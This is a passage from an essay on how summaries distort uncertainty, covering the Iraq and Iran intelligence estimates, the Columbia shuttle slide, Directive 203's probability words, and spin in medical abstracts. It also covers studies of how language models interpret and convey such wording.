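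The drafters had a good defence. Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, said he had kept the two main authors in his office for several afternoons telling them to "prove it", and that they had. Intelligence chiefs were still repeating the estimate's main findings in early 2012. The drafters had also written for senior officials who knew the subject. The agency heads decided on 27 November not to publish, and Bush overruled them within days, partly because he expected a leak. Hadley then felt he could not rewrite the text for the public, because Congress would have compared the two versions and accused the White House of manipulation. Thomas Fingar, who oversaw the estimate, complained that "spin and fantasy" had displaced serious discussion of the findings.

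John Bolton, Bush's former ambassador to the United Nations, asked the critics' best question: if the halt was not the most important point, why was it the first sentence? Treverton calls Bolton's attack "overheated but not wrong". The agency heads had put the halt first because it was the biggest change from their 2005 assessment, and new rules required them to draw attention to changes. But the halt was not what mattered most for policy. Treverton also faults the key judgments for never explaining that the supply of enriched material would set the pace of any Iranian bomb, which even a reader who studied every footnote would have needed to know already.

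Other critics attacked the analysis itself. The agencies attributed the halt mainly to international scrutiny and pressure, but Henry Kissinger asked whether the American invasion of Iraq had frightened Iran instead. Rewording the first sentence would not have answered his objection, because it was about the evidence.

In the Iraq white paper, the drafters had taken the doubts out. The Iran key judgments stated the limits on the same page as the claim, and the public text was nearly identical to the classified one, but people still misread the claim. The opening sentence was accurate under the footnote's definition of "nuclear weapons program", but most people who heard it had a broader meaning in mind. Treverton recommends that drafters assume their key judgments will become public, and he thinks this estimate should have opened with a warning that it was not about Iran's civil programme.

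### Columbia, 2003

When Columbia launched in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers on the Debris Assessment Team tried to work out how much damage the foam had done. They relied on a computer model called Crater, which predicts how deeply debris will penetrate the shuttle's protective tiles. Managers accepted that the crew were in no danger. The shuttle broke apart on its return on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

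The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reprinted one of the engineers' briefing slides, with an analysis by Edward Tufte, a Yale specialist in presenting information. The slide was titled "Review Of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". A manager could easily take "conservatism" to mean that the real damage would be less than predicted, but according to Tufte it referred to the choice of models.

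Below the title came 11 short sentences on several levels of bullet points. The most important one, at the bottom, stated that the flight conditions were "significantly outside of test database", and the line under it gave the foam's volume as 1,920 cubic inches, against 3 for the test pieces. The foam was thus 640 times as large as anything in the data behind the model, though later analysis reduced the ratio to about 400. Tufte suggested a more accurate title, "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models."

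The slide was only one stage of the shortening. The engineers had already cut their briefing to fit the schedule, and it still took 40 minutes. A manager then reduced it to a three-minute item for the Mission Management Team, which made the decisions. According to a passage from the board's report reproduced in *Columbia Accident Investigation Board* (Tufte, 2003), the engineers had described their analysis as incomplete and uncertain, but the manager took it to be "rigorous and quantitative". The uncertainties were lost when he condensed the formal presentation into an informal spoken one. The decisive fact, which had been on the last line of a slide, was also missing from the spoken version.

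Tufte blames PowerPoint, arguing that its bullet points encourage thin, fragmented reasoning and that engineers should write technical reports instead. The board agreed at least that NASA used slides too often where it needed papers. Several people who commented on Tufte's page disagreed, arguing that muddled thinking would have been just as muddled in a report. One of them, David Glover, rewrote the slide as three bullet points: the tests used small pieces of foam, the piece that struck the shuttle was far larger, and "We don't know how much damage this could cause." His version understates the difference in size, but it shows that a warning can be stated plainly in bullet points. When another commenter asked for a scientific comparison of slides with other formats, Tufte replied that the world was already running a "massive uncontrolled" test of PowerPoint on unwilling audiences. His case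 studies and several thousand slides can show that bad slides are common, but not that the format causes bad decisions.

It is also uncertain whether a plainer slide would have changed the outcome, though it would have removed one excuse for missing the problem. The board found that the leader of the management team rushed towards a "preconceived bottom line" that the foam was no threat to the flight. Managers had already refused the engineers' request for photographs of the wing, so even with a plainer slide, the engineers would have had to prove the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that might have shown it.

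### Directive 203 and the dispute over enforcing it

After Iraq, Congress required the new Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to assign someone responsibility for the quality of finished analysis. ODNI issued Intelligence Community Directive 203 in June 2007 as a result, and revised it in 2015 and 2023. Besides the rules on clear messages and coherent reasoning described earlier, the directive requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain the uncertainty behind major judgments, separate information from their own assumptions, consider alternatives, and explain how a judgment differs from earlier ones. It also includes a table of probability words.

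Several of these rules address what went wrong over Iraq. An analyst who followed them could not write that Baghdad "has" weapons when the evidence was old stocks and suspicious purchases. The rules offer less protection against what happened with Iran. Fingar had his standards staff review that estimate independently before the agency heads met, but the misleading sentence still came first, partly because of the rule on explaining changes. A reviewer can confirm that the analysis supports a sentence without being able to predict how an outside reader will understand it.

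It is also hard to measure how well analysts follow the rules. Evaluators grade finished reports with a rating scale based on the directive. In *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound*, van Gelder (2019) asks whether the scale is reliable and valid, and how evaluators should combine the separate grades into one score. If two evaluators can grade the same report differently, a poor grade may reflect the evaluator as much as the analysis. Van Gelder also noted that the document describing the scale did not appear to be public.

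The standards can become the subject of a political fight. On 20 February 2026, the CIA (2026) announced that its director, John Ratcliffe, had ordered 19 intelligence products to be retracted or substantially revised. It said they did not meet the standards of tradecraft and were not "independent of political consideration". The President's Intelligence Advisory Board had identified them after reviewing hundreds of reports from the previous decade, and an internal review led by Michael Ellis, the deputy director, reached the same conclusion. The CIA released redacted versions of three, which covered women's role in white extremist recruitment, pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa, and shortages of contraceptives during the pandemic.

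In *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics*, Stabile (2026) argues that the retractions were themselves political. He cites reports that former officials who read the three papers found no bias or poor tradecraft, only the policy priorities of earlier administrations. He adds that the president's appointees to the advisory board include Devin Nunes, a former congressman known for disputing the agencies' findings on foreign interference in the 2016 election. He also argues that later events support the paper on extremism, which described women taking on newer roles in propaganda and recruitment. In 2025, an American court sentenced Dallas Humber, a woman who had done such work for the Terrorgram Collective, to 30 years in prison.

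Humber's case supports the paper's conclusion but doesn't settle whether the paper met the standards in 2021, since a poorly supported conclusion can turn out to be right. The point about policy priorities is stronger, because analysts are supposed to write about what concerns the government of the day, so an unwelcome topic is not in itself evidence of bias. To show bias, the CIA would need to identify judgments that went beyond their evidence, as the Senate committee did for Iraq. It identified none in its announcement. Outsiders can look for such judgments in the three redacted papers, but the CIA has not released the other 16.

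## How readers turn probability words into numbers

A *verbal probability* is a word or phrase, such as "likely", that stands for a chance. People misread verbal probabilities much as they misread "nuclear weapons program" in the 2007 Iran estimate. Even when a summary copies one exactly from the analysis, the reader can come away with a number the analyst didn't intend.

### "Serious possibility"

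In March 1951 the US intelligence agencies issued an estimate concluding that a Soviet bloc invasion of Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board responsible for such estimates, what odds the phrase stood for. In his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalls answering that the odds were about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

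Kent then asked the other board members what they had meant. One had meant odds of about 20 to 80, another had meant 80 to 20, and the rest fell in between. They had worked on the sentence together and approved it without writing down a number or noticing that they disagreed.

Kent and his colleague Max Foster tried to give probability words fixed meanings. They first attached odds to 11 phrases, but decided the distinctions were finer than the evidence could support. Their next chart started from the odds and had only five levels between impossibility and certainty. "Probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12 points, and "probably not" meant 30%, give or take about 10. They used "possible" only for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and they banned modifiers, which ruled out "serious possibility". Some colleagues pasted the chart on their walls, others laughed at it, and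 Kent gave up hope of an agreed vocabulary.

His phrase, "serious possibility", was unusually unclear. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a survey from the same period in which 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers put numbers on 41 expressions. Wark counted a consensus when at least 70% of the answers fell within ten points of the most common one. "Serious possibility" fell well short, with only about half of each group in that range. "Unlikely" met the threshold, with about eight in ten analysts and policy officers within ten points of the most common answer, 20%. Even so, about one in five chose a number more than ten points away.

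### Likelihood and analytic confidence

The agencies eventually adopted a table much like Kent's. ODNI's Directive 203 requires analysts to express likelihood with one of two sets of terms and strongly encourages them not to mix the sets.

| Chance | First set of terms | Second set of terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
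| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

Some of the bands are wide. "Very unlikely" covers both a 5% chance and a 20% chance, which is four times as high. Neighbouring bands also share an edge, so an analyst who believes the chance is exactly 20% could choose either "very unlikely" or "unlikely".

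Analysts express confidence on a separate scale from probability, usually as high, moderate or low. Anyone can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. An analyst who knows nothing about either candidate in a two-way election might also say 50%, but with low confidence. Confidence matters to an overseer because it indicates whether waiting for more information is likely to change the number. If the supplier memo's 35% came from a single rumour, a week of enquiries could change it a lot.

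The directive bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A paper by the National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence officers, traces this rule to complaints from senior readers. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, a deputy director of national intelligence, told analysts preparing the President's Daily Brief to separate the two, and ODNI extended the rule in 2015. The confusion persisted, according to the paper, which covers events up to April 2019. Agencies disagreed about what confidence should measure. All gave most weight to source quality, but some also counted the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. Most products seemed to default to "moderate" confidence.

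The probability and confidence scales are also less independent than the rule implies. In an invented example from the National Intelligence University paper, analysts judge that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow but have low confidence in this judgment. The paper calls this nonsensical, since anyone with such weak evidence should not be nearly certain. But a forecast near 50% can go with any level of confidence. The paper relies on complaints and internal reviews, which show that readers were confused but not what they took "moderate confidence" to mean.

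### Putting the number next to the word

A table of definitions helps only readers who know what is in it. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested four ways of giving readers the numbers in Directive 203. Their 924 participants were members of the public, just over half of them in Australia. Each participant read eight sentences from US intelligence reports. Each sentence contained "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely", and participants gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the writers meant.

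One group saw only the words. Another could click a link to the full table, and a third could hold the mouse over a word to see its range. The fourth saw the range in brackets after the word, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

Wintle and colleagues scored each answer by how much the participant's range overlapped with the official one. For example, a participant who thinks "very unlikely" means 1–15% shares 10 percentage points with the official range of 5–20%. Together the two ranges cover 19 points, so the score is 10/19, or about 53%.

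| Format | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to the table | 39% | 64% |
| Range appears under the mouse | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

The overlap score penalizes anyone who gives a narrow range well inside the official one. The best estimates don't have that problem, and they give the same ranking of the four formats.

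The link did little because people rarely used it. Only 47% of that group opened the table, and those who did opened it for an average of two sentences out of eight. Overall, the table was opened for about one sentence in eight (0.47 × 2/8 ≈ 0.12), the same rate that Wintle and colleagues cite from an earlier experiment with climate reports. So r, the chance of opening the supporting material, was low even though the material was a short table, one click away, and covered exactly what participants were being asked about, and few twelve-page analyses will be opened more often.

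Readers disagreed more about negative words than positive ones. Best estimates for "unlikely" had a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) of about 21 points, compared with 13 for "likely". "Unlikely to deliver" and "likely to fail" can describe the same bad news about a supplier or a treatment, but readers will probably agree more about what probability the second phrase implies.

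A later experiment tested whether probability words add anything to a number. Its 1,202 participants, from Canada and the United States, saw NATO's table, in which "unlikely" means 10–40% and "likely" means 60–90%. They then read a forecast about the survival of displaced civilians, given in words, in numbers or in both. Numbers alone worked as well as numbers with words, and both worked much better than words alone. This held even for people who chose to look at the table again just before answering.

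In the words-only group, the median answer was close to 50% for both "unlikely" and "likely". Some participants may have repeated the "half" in the forecast, which was about whether half of the civilians would survive or die. But 11% of the group put their lowest, highest and best estimates all at about 50%, compared with 0.3% of each group that saw numbers, so some people may not translate these words into numbers at all.

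### Advice hidden in a word

Probability words also suggest what to do. A friend who means a 20% chance of coming to dinner might say there is "some chance" or that it is "doubtful", but only "some chance" would lead the host to set a place. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment with "some possibility" of helping as one whose benefit was "quite uncertain". Other participants had given the two phrases the same probability.

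*Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) examined how the wording of a forecast affects an adviser's reputation. In two experiments, with 258 and 601 participants, a financial adviser forecast whether a share would rise substantially. Some participants read that a substantial rise was "unlikely" or "likely", while others read a figure of about 20 or 25%, or about 70 or 75%. They then learned that they had acted on the forecast, and how the share had performed.

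When the forecast was low, participants rated the adviser who had said "unlikely" as less credible than the one who had given a number if the share rose, and more credible if it did not. For high forecasts, using words or numbers made no difference to credibility. Collins and Mandel suggest that people heard "unlikely" as advice not to buy and judged the adviser on that advice, whereas "about a 25% chance" gave a less definite hint, so the adviser had less credibility to gain or lose. In the second experiment, participants did say that the words conveyed a recommendation more clearly than a probability, and that the numbers did the reverse.

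The ratings in the second experiment depended mainly on whether the implied advice had turned out well. Once Collins and Mandel accounted for that, the measured accuracy of the forecast made almost no difference. This is a poor way to learn which advisers to trust. An event forecast at 25% should happen one time in four, so a single rise in the share price is weak evidence of the forecast's quality. Collins and Mandel recommend that experts give forecasts in numbers and argue for their advice separately. An overseer can then accept the 35% and still disagree about whether to hire a second supplier.

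### Do numbers make readers reckless?

Many intelligence professionals have worried that numbers would make guesses look scientific. A 2007 National Intelligence Estimate said that precise figures "would imply more rigor than we intend". Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser drew testable predictions from this worry in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017). If numbers create an illusion of rigour, they should make decision-makers more willing to take risks and less willing to wait for more information.

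In one study, 407 officials on advanced military courses, most of them American officers of about the rank of colonel, read about a proposed hostage rescue, drone strike or aid to local forces. The descriptions gave the chances either in words or in percentages. The officials then used seven-point scales to rate their support for acting and for waiting. Another 1,458 members of the public took the same test online.

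Support for risky action was lower or about the same when probabilities were given as numbers instead of words. Among 199 officials who read only about the hostage rescue, average support for going ahead was 5.3 with words and 4.5 with numbers, while support for waiting was 3.1 with words and 4.1 with numbers. The online participants were also less willing to act when given numbers. Among the other 208 officials, who read all three scenarios, overall support was only 0.1 points lower with numbers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

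In the version of the rescue given to the 199 officials, the forecast that the hostages were at the suspected site was either "likely" or "65%". Wintle's participants took "likely" in a sentence to mean 73% on average. If the officials read it the same way, those who saw "65%" had a worse forecast, which may explain their caution. On that explanation, numbers stop readers from replacing the analyst's estimate with a more optimistic one, rather than making them careful in general.

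In a second experiment, Friedman and colleagues asked participants to estimate the chances that statements about world affairs were true, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Participants who answered in percentages scored worse than those who chose from seven phrases. *It Matters Whether Probabilities are Expressed in Numbers Versus Words* (2016), an earlier version of the study, reports the size of the difference in Brier scores. A Brier score is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives 95% to a false statement scores 0.95², or about 0.90, while someone who gives it 80% scores 0.64.

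The officials who used percentages scored 13% worse than those who used words, and online participants who used percentages scored 11% worse. The reason was overconfidence, especially among the weakest forecasters. A person who feels nearly sure may write "95%", but given a list of words may choose "very likely", which also covers lower probabilities. The gap depends on how the words are converted to numbers, and it falls to 6% for the officials and 4% for the online participants when Directive 203's ranges are used.

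### The case for words

Kent called the colleagues who resisted his chart "poets". They liked phrases such as "may well" because these suggested the odds without committing the writer to any. They also argued that many readers were poets too, and would miss a precise meaning however carefully the writer expressed it. Kent admitted this but said he deplored it.

The experiments suggest that he conceded too much. In Wintle's study, less numerate people matched the official ranges less well, as the poets would have predicted, but almost all the participants who gave 50% for everything were in the group that saw only words. Numbers seem to be most helpful to less numerate readers, the people the poets wanted to spare from them.

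A vague word is a bad way to avoid false precision, though the concern is reasonable. An analyst who can't justify "35%" can write "20 to 45%", or give the figure and add that the evidence is thin. Friedman and colleagues similarly argue that fear of implying too much confidence is a reason to state confidence separately. When nobody has any basis for estimating the odds, Kent's bare "possible" is more honest than a number.

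Writers find words easier to use than numbers. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that added scores out of ten to its probability words between 2004 and 2011. Its analysts resisted at first, partly because they feared readers would think somebody had calculated the figures. They later got used to the scores, and the unit's director reported that people paid more attention to the judgments.

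Replacing a number with "very likely" hides overconfidence from the reader but leaves the estimate uncorrected. This weakens the best remaining argument for words, which is that people who write in numbers are overconfident. An agency that keeps the numbers can at least check how often its 95% forecasts come true and train its analysts accordingly.

### When a language model chooses the word

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to put a number on 11 probability expressions, ten times each, and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and gave about the same numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". Their numbers for the other expressions tended to be higher. The largest gap was for "possible",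 which the models put at about 51% and people at 37%. The gap also seemed about two points larger for "unlikely" and "improbable" than for "likely" and "probable", a difference that Petridis and colleagues treat as suggestive.

If models use probability words the same way when writing as when reading, readers will tend to underestimate the risks that models describe. When a model uses "unlikely" for a 30% risk, readers will often take it to mean 20%.

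Petridis and colleagues also asked each model to turn a number into a word and then, in a separate query, to turn its own word back into a number. The most advanced models usually returned a number close to the original, but a few models did no better than chance. The test resembles one model writing a report in words and another summarising it or acting on it. In real reports, though, the words describe particular claims, which can affect how a model interprets them. Petridis and colleagues cite Belem and colleagues, who found that models assign a higher probability to the same phrase when they already rate the statement it describes as true. People do this too, but much less. A model that already rates the supplier as sound may therefore take "likely to deliver" to mean a higher probability than the writer intended.

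A model can give "likely" the same meaning as people do, yet use it for answers that aren't likely to be right. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, tested for this in GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, both older models. They collected the numbers people assign to 115 expressions of uncertainty, had the models answer science, medicine and mathematics questions using such expressions, and converted the models' words into those numbers. If the words are informative, wrong answers should sound more doubtful than right ones. This happened more often than chance would predict in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. But when GPT-4o answered school-level arithmetic problems, its wrong answers tended to sound surer than its right ones.

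Duan and colleagues then worked out new values for each model's expressions, based on how often the model was right when it used each one. With these values, the words predicted errors about as well as methods that make the model answer the same question many times. The words did contain information, but interpreting them correctly required separate values for each model. An overseer with one summary and no record of the model's past answers can only give the words their ordinary human meanings.

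Asking the model for a percentage instead of a word removes the ambiguity but may not improve the estimate. A model's internal confidence is partly visible in its token probabilities, the chances it assigns to each possible next piece of text. According to a review by Steyvers and Peters, cited by Petridis and colleagues, a model's stated confidence is less reliable than this internal signal and more likely to be too high. Petridis and colleagues also cite Tanneru and colleagues, who found that models' stated scores were almost always near the maximum, whether or not the answer was correct. Such scores give readers little help in telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

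Petridis and colleagues describe a study in which Steyvers and colleagues found that people systematically overestimate how accurate models' answers are. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more accurate. An overseer may therefore trust a fluent half-page more than a blunt sentence that expresses the same doubt.

Much less is known about professional readers. In *Yes, No, Maybe So*, written at a US government laboratory, Dreslin and Baweja (2025) say it is unclear how analysts interpret the uncertainty that AI systems report, and propose interviewing some to find out. They cite an experiment by Dhami and colleagues that compared probability words with visual displays. Intelligence analysts responded slightly more to differences between the words than to differences between the displays, but their responses were inconsistent in every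 format.

### From 35% to "unlikely"

Suppose that the summary of the supplier memo describes the 35% chance of failure as "unlikely". Under Directive 203, that is the correct word. The manufacturer must decide whether to pay for a second supplier. In this invented case, a second supplier costs $320,000 and would prevent a loss of $1 million if the first one failed. It is therefore worth paying for whenever the chance of failure, p, satisfies

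p × $1,000,000 > $320,000, or p > 32%

At 35%, the expected loss is $350,000, so the manufacturer should pay. Whether someone who reads "unlikely" would pay depends on the number they attach to the word, and the studies differ a great deal on that number.

| Readers | What "unlikely" meant to them | Share who would go without a second supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Policy officers in Wark's survey | 79% of them gave 10–30% | At least 79% |
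| Wintle and colleagues' participants | 29% on average, standard deviation 21 points | About 56% |
| Collins and Mandel's participants | 48% on average, standard deviation 27 points | About 27% |

The last two shares are rough estimates, based on the assumption that the answers follow a bell curve. Even so, between a quarter and four-fifths of readers would make the wrong decision after reading an accurate summary.

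In this case, the mistake costs only $30,000 on average, because going without the second supplier saves $320,000 but carries an expected loss of $350,000. But the directive also allows "unlikely" for a 45% chance, and the same mistake would then cost $130,000. If the summary has also dropped the condition about the bank loan, and the bank refuses to renew the loan, the chance of failure is 70% and the average cost rises to $380,000.

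Adding the official range in brackets, as in Wintle's best format, would bring readers' interpretations closer together, but the right choice would still be unclear because 20–45% includes chances on both sides of 32%. A reader who took the midpoint, 32.5%, would choose correctly by only half a percentage point. Writing "35%" would remove that doubt. But someone who checked the summary against the analysis would have no reason to object to "unlikely", since the directive applies that word to a 35% chance.

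## What medical trials show about readers who see only the abstract

The experiments on probability words changed one word or number at a time. Medical researchers have tested whole conclusions that don't match the results, by giving some readers a misleading summary and others a corrected one.

Most of this work concerns the abstract, the summary of methods, results and conclusion at the top of a journal article. Doctors often read only the abstract. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that clinicians are 2.4 times as likely to read an abstract as a full article, and that the abstract alone is enough to change most clinicians' decisions about care.

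### How common spin is

Before a clinical trial starts, researchers normally choose a primary outcome, the measure by which they will judge the treatment. If chance could easily explain the difference between the groups on that measure, the result is not statistically significant, and the trial has failed to show that the treatment works better. *Spin* is reporting, deliberate or not, that makes a treatment look better than the study's results justify. It typically appears in the conclusion of the abstract.

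Boutron and colleagues (2010), in *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results*, examined 616 trial reports published in December 2006 and found 72 with a clear primary outcome and a non-significant result. In the abstracts of those 72, 58% had spin in the conclusion and 38% in the results section. In the main text, 50% had spin in the conclusions and 29% in the results section. A doctor who went straight from the abstract to the article's conclusion would often have found the same spin again, and would have done better to check the figures in the results section.

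Later audits found similar rates. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* (Khan and colleagues, 2019) found spin in 48% of the abstract conclusions of 93 failed heart trials. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) gives a range of 47 to 71% of abstracts across medical fields. All these percentages are only for trials that missed their main target, where the temptation to spin the results is greatest.

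The change in wording can be slight, as in a breast cancer trial that Yun and colleagues reprint. The trial compared two drugs, which they call treatment A and comparator B, in 400 women whose cancer had progressed during earlier hormone treatment.

| Outcome | Treatment A | Comparator B | Could chance explain the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time until the cancer progressed (primary outcome) | 5.4 months | 3.4 months | Yes |
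| Share of tumours that responded | 17.5% | 17.5% | No difference |
| Share of patients with some clinical benefit | 42.2% | 36.1% | Yes |
| Median duration of response, among patients who responded | 19.0 months | 10.8 months | Probably not: across all patients, A's average was 1.35 times B's |

The trial's conclusion was that A was "at least as effective as comparator B". But the hazard ratio, which compares how fast the cancer progressed in the two groups, was 0.92, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.74 to 1.14. The data were therefore consistent with anything from a 26% lower rate of progression on A to a 14% higher one, which would make A less effective than B.

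Researchers who later rewrote the abstract to remove the spin changed the conclusion to "not more effective". Strictly, that goes too far in the other direction, because the data were also consistent with a worthwhile benefit. "The trial did not show that A was more effective" would have been accurate. Both versions gave the hazard ratio and its confidence interval, so a reader who understood them could have corrected either conclusion without opening the article.

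### The SPIIN trial

In *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*, Boutron and colleagues (2014) report a randomised trial, called SPIIN, that tested whether expert readers make that correction. They took 30 abstracts with spin from failed cancer trials and wrote a second version of each without the spin, within 25 words of the original length. They removed author and journal names and replaced drug names with labels such as "treatment A".

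The readers were 300 clinicians who had published trials, run them or reviewed French national research grants. Half rated an original abstract and half rated a rewritten one, on scales from 0 to 10. The ASCO Post's *Abstract 'Spin' Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* gives the average scores.

| Question | With spin | Without spin | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would treatment A benefit patients? | 3.6 | 2.9 | +0.71 |
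| How rigorous was the study? | 4.5 | 5.1 | −0.59 |
| How important is the study? | 4.6 | 4.9 | −0.38, possibly chance |
| Do you want to read the full article? | 5.1 | 4.3 | +0.77 |
| Would another trial be interesting? | 4.8 | 4.2 | +0.64, possibly chance |

Spin raised the clinicians' opinion of the treatment slightly. The 95% confidence interval for the first difference ran from 0.07 to 1.35, so the true effect could be negligible or about twice as large as measured. Assuming the ratings follow a bell curve, a rough calculation from that interval suggests that a randomly chosen reader of the spun abstract would rate the treatment higher than a randomly chosen reader of the version without spin a little under 60% of the time. If spin had no effect, the figure would be 50%.

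The clinicians also rated the spun studies as less rigorous, which suggests that some of them sensed a problem, but they still rated the treatments as more beneficial. SPIIN reports average ratings, which can't show how many readers identified the fault.

Spin seems to make clinicians more interested in reading the full article, which could raise r in the earlier formula. But SPIIN recorded only what clinicians said they wanted, not whether they read anything. Their reason for wanting the article also matters, because a clinician who distrusts the abstract will look for the flaw, whereas one who is excited by the treatment may look for the dose. If excitement is the main reason, a conclusion that wrongly plays down a result would be harder to catch than one that exaggerates it, because it gives readers less reason to open the article.

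Three years later, *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature* (Chiu, Grundy and Bero, 2017) reviewed 35 reports on spin and found only two that had examined its effect on readers.

### Patients reading the news

Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019), in *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news*, repeated the test on 900 members of an American online community, nearly all of them patients. Each read one news story about a drug, either as published or rewritten without spin, and rated from 0 to 10 how likely the drug was to benefit patients.

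Spin raised the rating by 1.7 points for stories about laboratory and animal studies, 1.8 for early trials without randomisation, and 2.3 for large randomised trials. For the large randomised trials, the average rating was 7.2 with spin and 4.9 without. By the same rough calculation, if one reader of each version were picked at random, the reader of the spun story would be more optimistic about 74% of the time.

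The 2019 team suggests several reasons why the effect was larger than in SPIIN. The readers had less research experience, the news stories contained more spin, and abstracts give details, such as the number of patients and the size of the effect, that let readers form their own opinion. The design probably contributed too. The researchers had looked for stories with a lot of spin, and when they rewrote them they also added warnings, for example that fewer than 1% of drugs tested on animals or cells win approval for patients. Some of the difference may therefore come from the warnings rather than from the removal of spin.

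News stories often take their spin from the abstract. *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* (2012) followed 41 trials from abstract to press release to news. Of the 17 abstracts with spin, 16 led to press releases and news with the same spin. Of the 24 abstracts without spin, three led to press releases and news with spin. In the 16 cases, someone who compared the news with the abstract would have found that they agreed. Similarly, the claim that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons" was identical in the Iraq white paper and the classified key judgments.

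### Tables that put the results beside the conclusion

Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, uses a format that makes this harder. Its summary-of-findings table has a row for each important outcome, showing the size of the effect and how certain the evidence is. *How to present an informative summary of findings table for systematic reviews*, by Hilgart, Miles and Chase, describes the table as a way to condense a review's key information into an accessible form. The table of the breast cancer trial above is a crude version for a single study, without the certainty ratings. Because the primary outcome is in the first row, readers can more easily question a conclusion based on the last row.

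Trials suggest that these tables help readers find figures faster. In one trial described in *The effectiveness and acceptability of evidence synthesis summary formats* (2022), readers took an average of 1.5 minutes to find the risk in the untreated group with a table and 4 minutes without one. With the table, 53% correctly identified the important outcomes, compared with 33% without it, but the trial was too small to rule out chance (P = 0.27). In another trial, readers rated a newer version of the table as more accessible than the standard one in six of seven respects.

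*The effectiveness of interventions to disseminate the results* (2024) reviews five studies of such formats, including one at a workshop in Nairobi where Kenyan health professionals were preparing national guidelines. All five aimed to improve how well people understood research results, which is a different task from noticing that a conclusion contradicts the results. A table could help with both, but the evidence on speed and comprehension doesn't establish that it helps more readers notice the contradiction. A trial could test this by printing a spun conclusion above the table and counting the readers who object.

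### Language models as readers of abstracts

Yun and colleagues gave the SPIIN abstracts to 22 language models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, and asked them the same questions the clinicians had answered. Spin raised the models' average rating of the treatment's benefit by 3.38 points, nearly five times the effect on clinicians. The gap may be partly because the clinicians were sceptical of both versions, giving average ratings of 3.6 with spin and 2.9 without, whereas a model such as GPT-4o Mini could rate one treatment 7 with spin and 3 without.

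When Yun's team asked whether an abstract contained spin, the models answered correctly 67% of the time on average, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 97% of the time. Even the models that were good at detecting spin were swayed by it more than the clinicians were. When a single prompt asked a model to look for spin and then rate the treatment, the average effect of spin fell from 3.38 points to 1.14. An overseer who asks only for a recommendation may therefore get one that doesn't account for a fault the model could have identified.

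The models also kept spin when they rewrote the abstracts in plain language at a ten-year-old's reading level. Three models that read these rewrites rated treatments as 2.5 to 4.3 points more beneficial when the original abstract contained spin. No human readers took part in that test. In another test, of 150 abstracts from other medical fields, spin raised the models' benefit ratings by only 1.99 points, but GPT-4o had written the supposedly spin-free versions and may have left some spin in.

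Newer models can accurately identify a trial's result from its abstract. Windisch, Koechli and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*, asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 whether 250 cancer trials had met their primary outcome. Given the title and abstract, all three were right 96 to 97% of the time. When the researchers edited the abstracts to reverse the result, the models' answers matched the edited text. But a model can correctly report that a trial failed and still describe the drug as promising. The study didn't ask the models to rate the treatments' benefit, so it doesn't show whether spin sways them as it did older models.

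An earlier study of the same 250 trials, *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* (Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues, 2026), gave OpenAI's o1 model either the conclusion alone or the full abstract. Of the 104 trials that had failed, o1 classified ten as successes when given only the conclusion but as failures when given the full abstract. Six of those ten conclusions never mentioned the primary outcome. Two others clearly stated which treatment had done better, but o1 mistook the older treatment for the one on trial.

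### Language models that widen the claim

A model can also add exaggeration that wasn't in the source. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. It looked for three changes that widen a claim's scope: from a specific group to a whole category, from the past tense to the present, and from a description to a recommendation.

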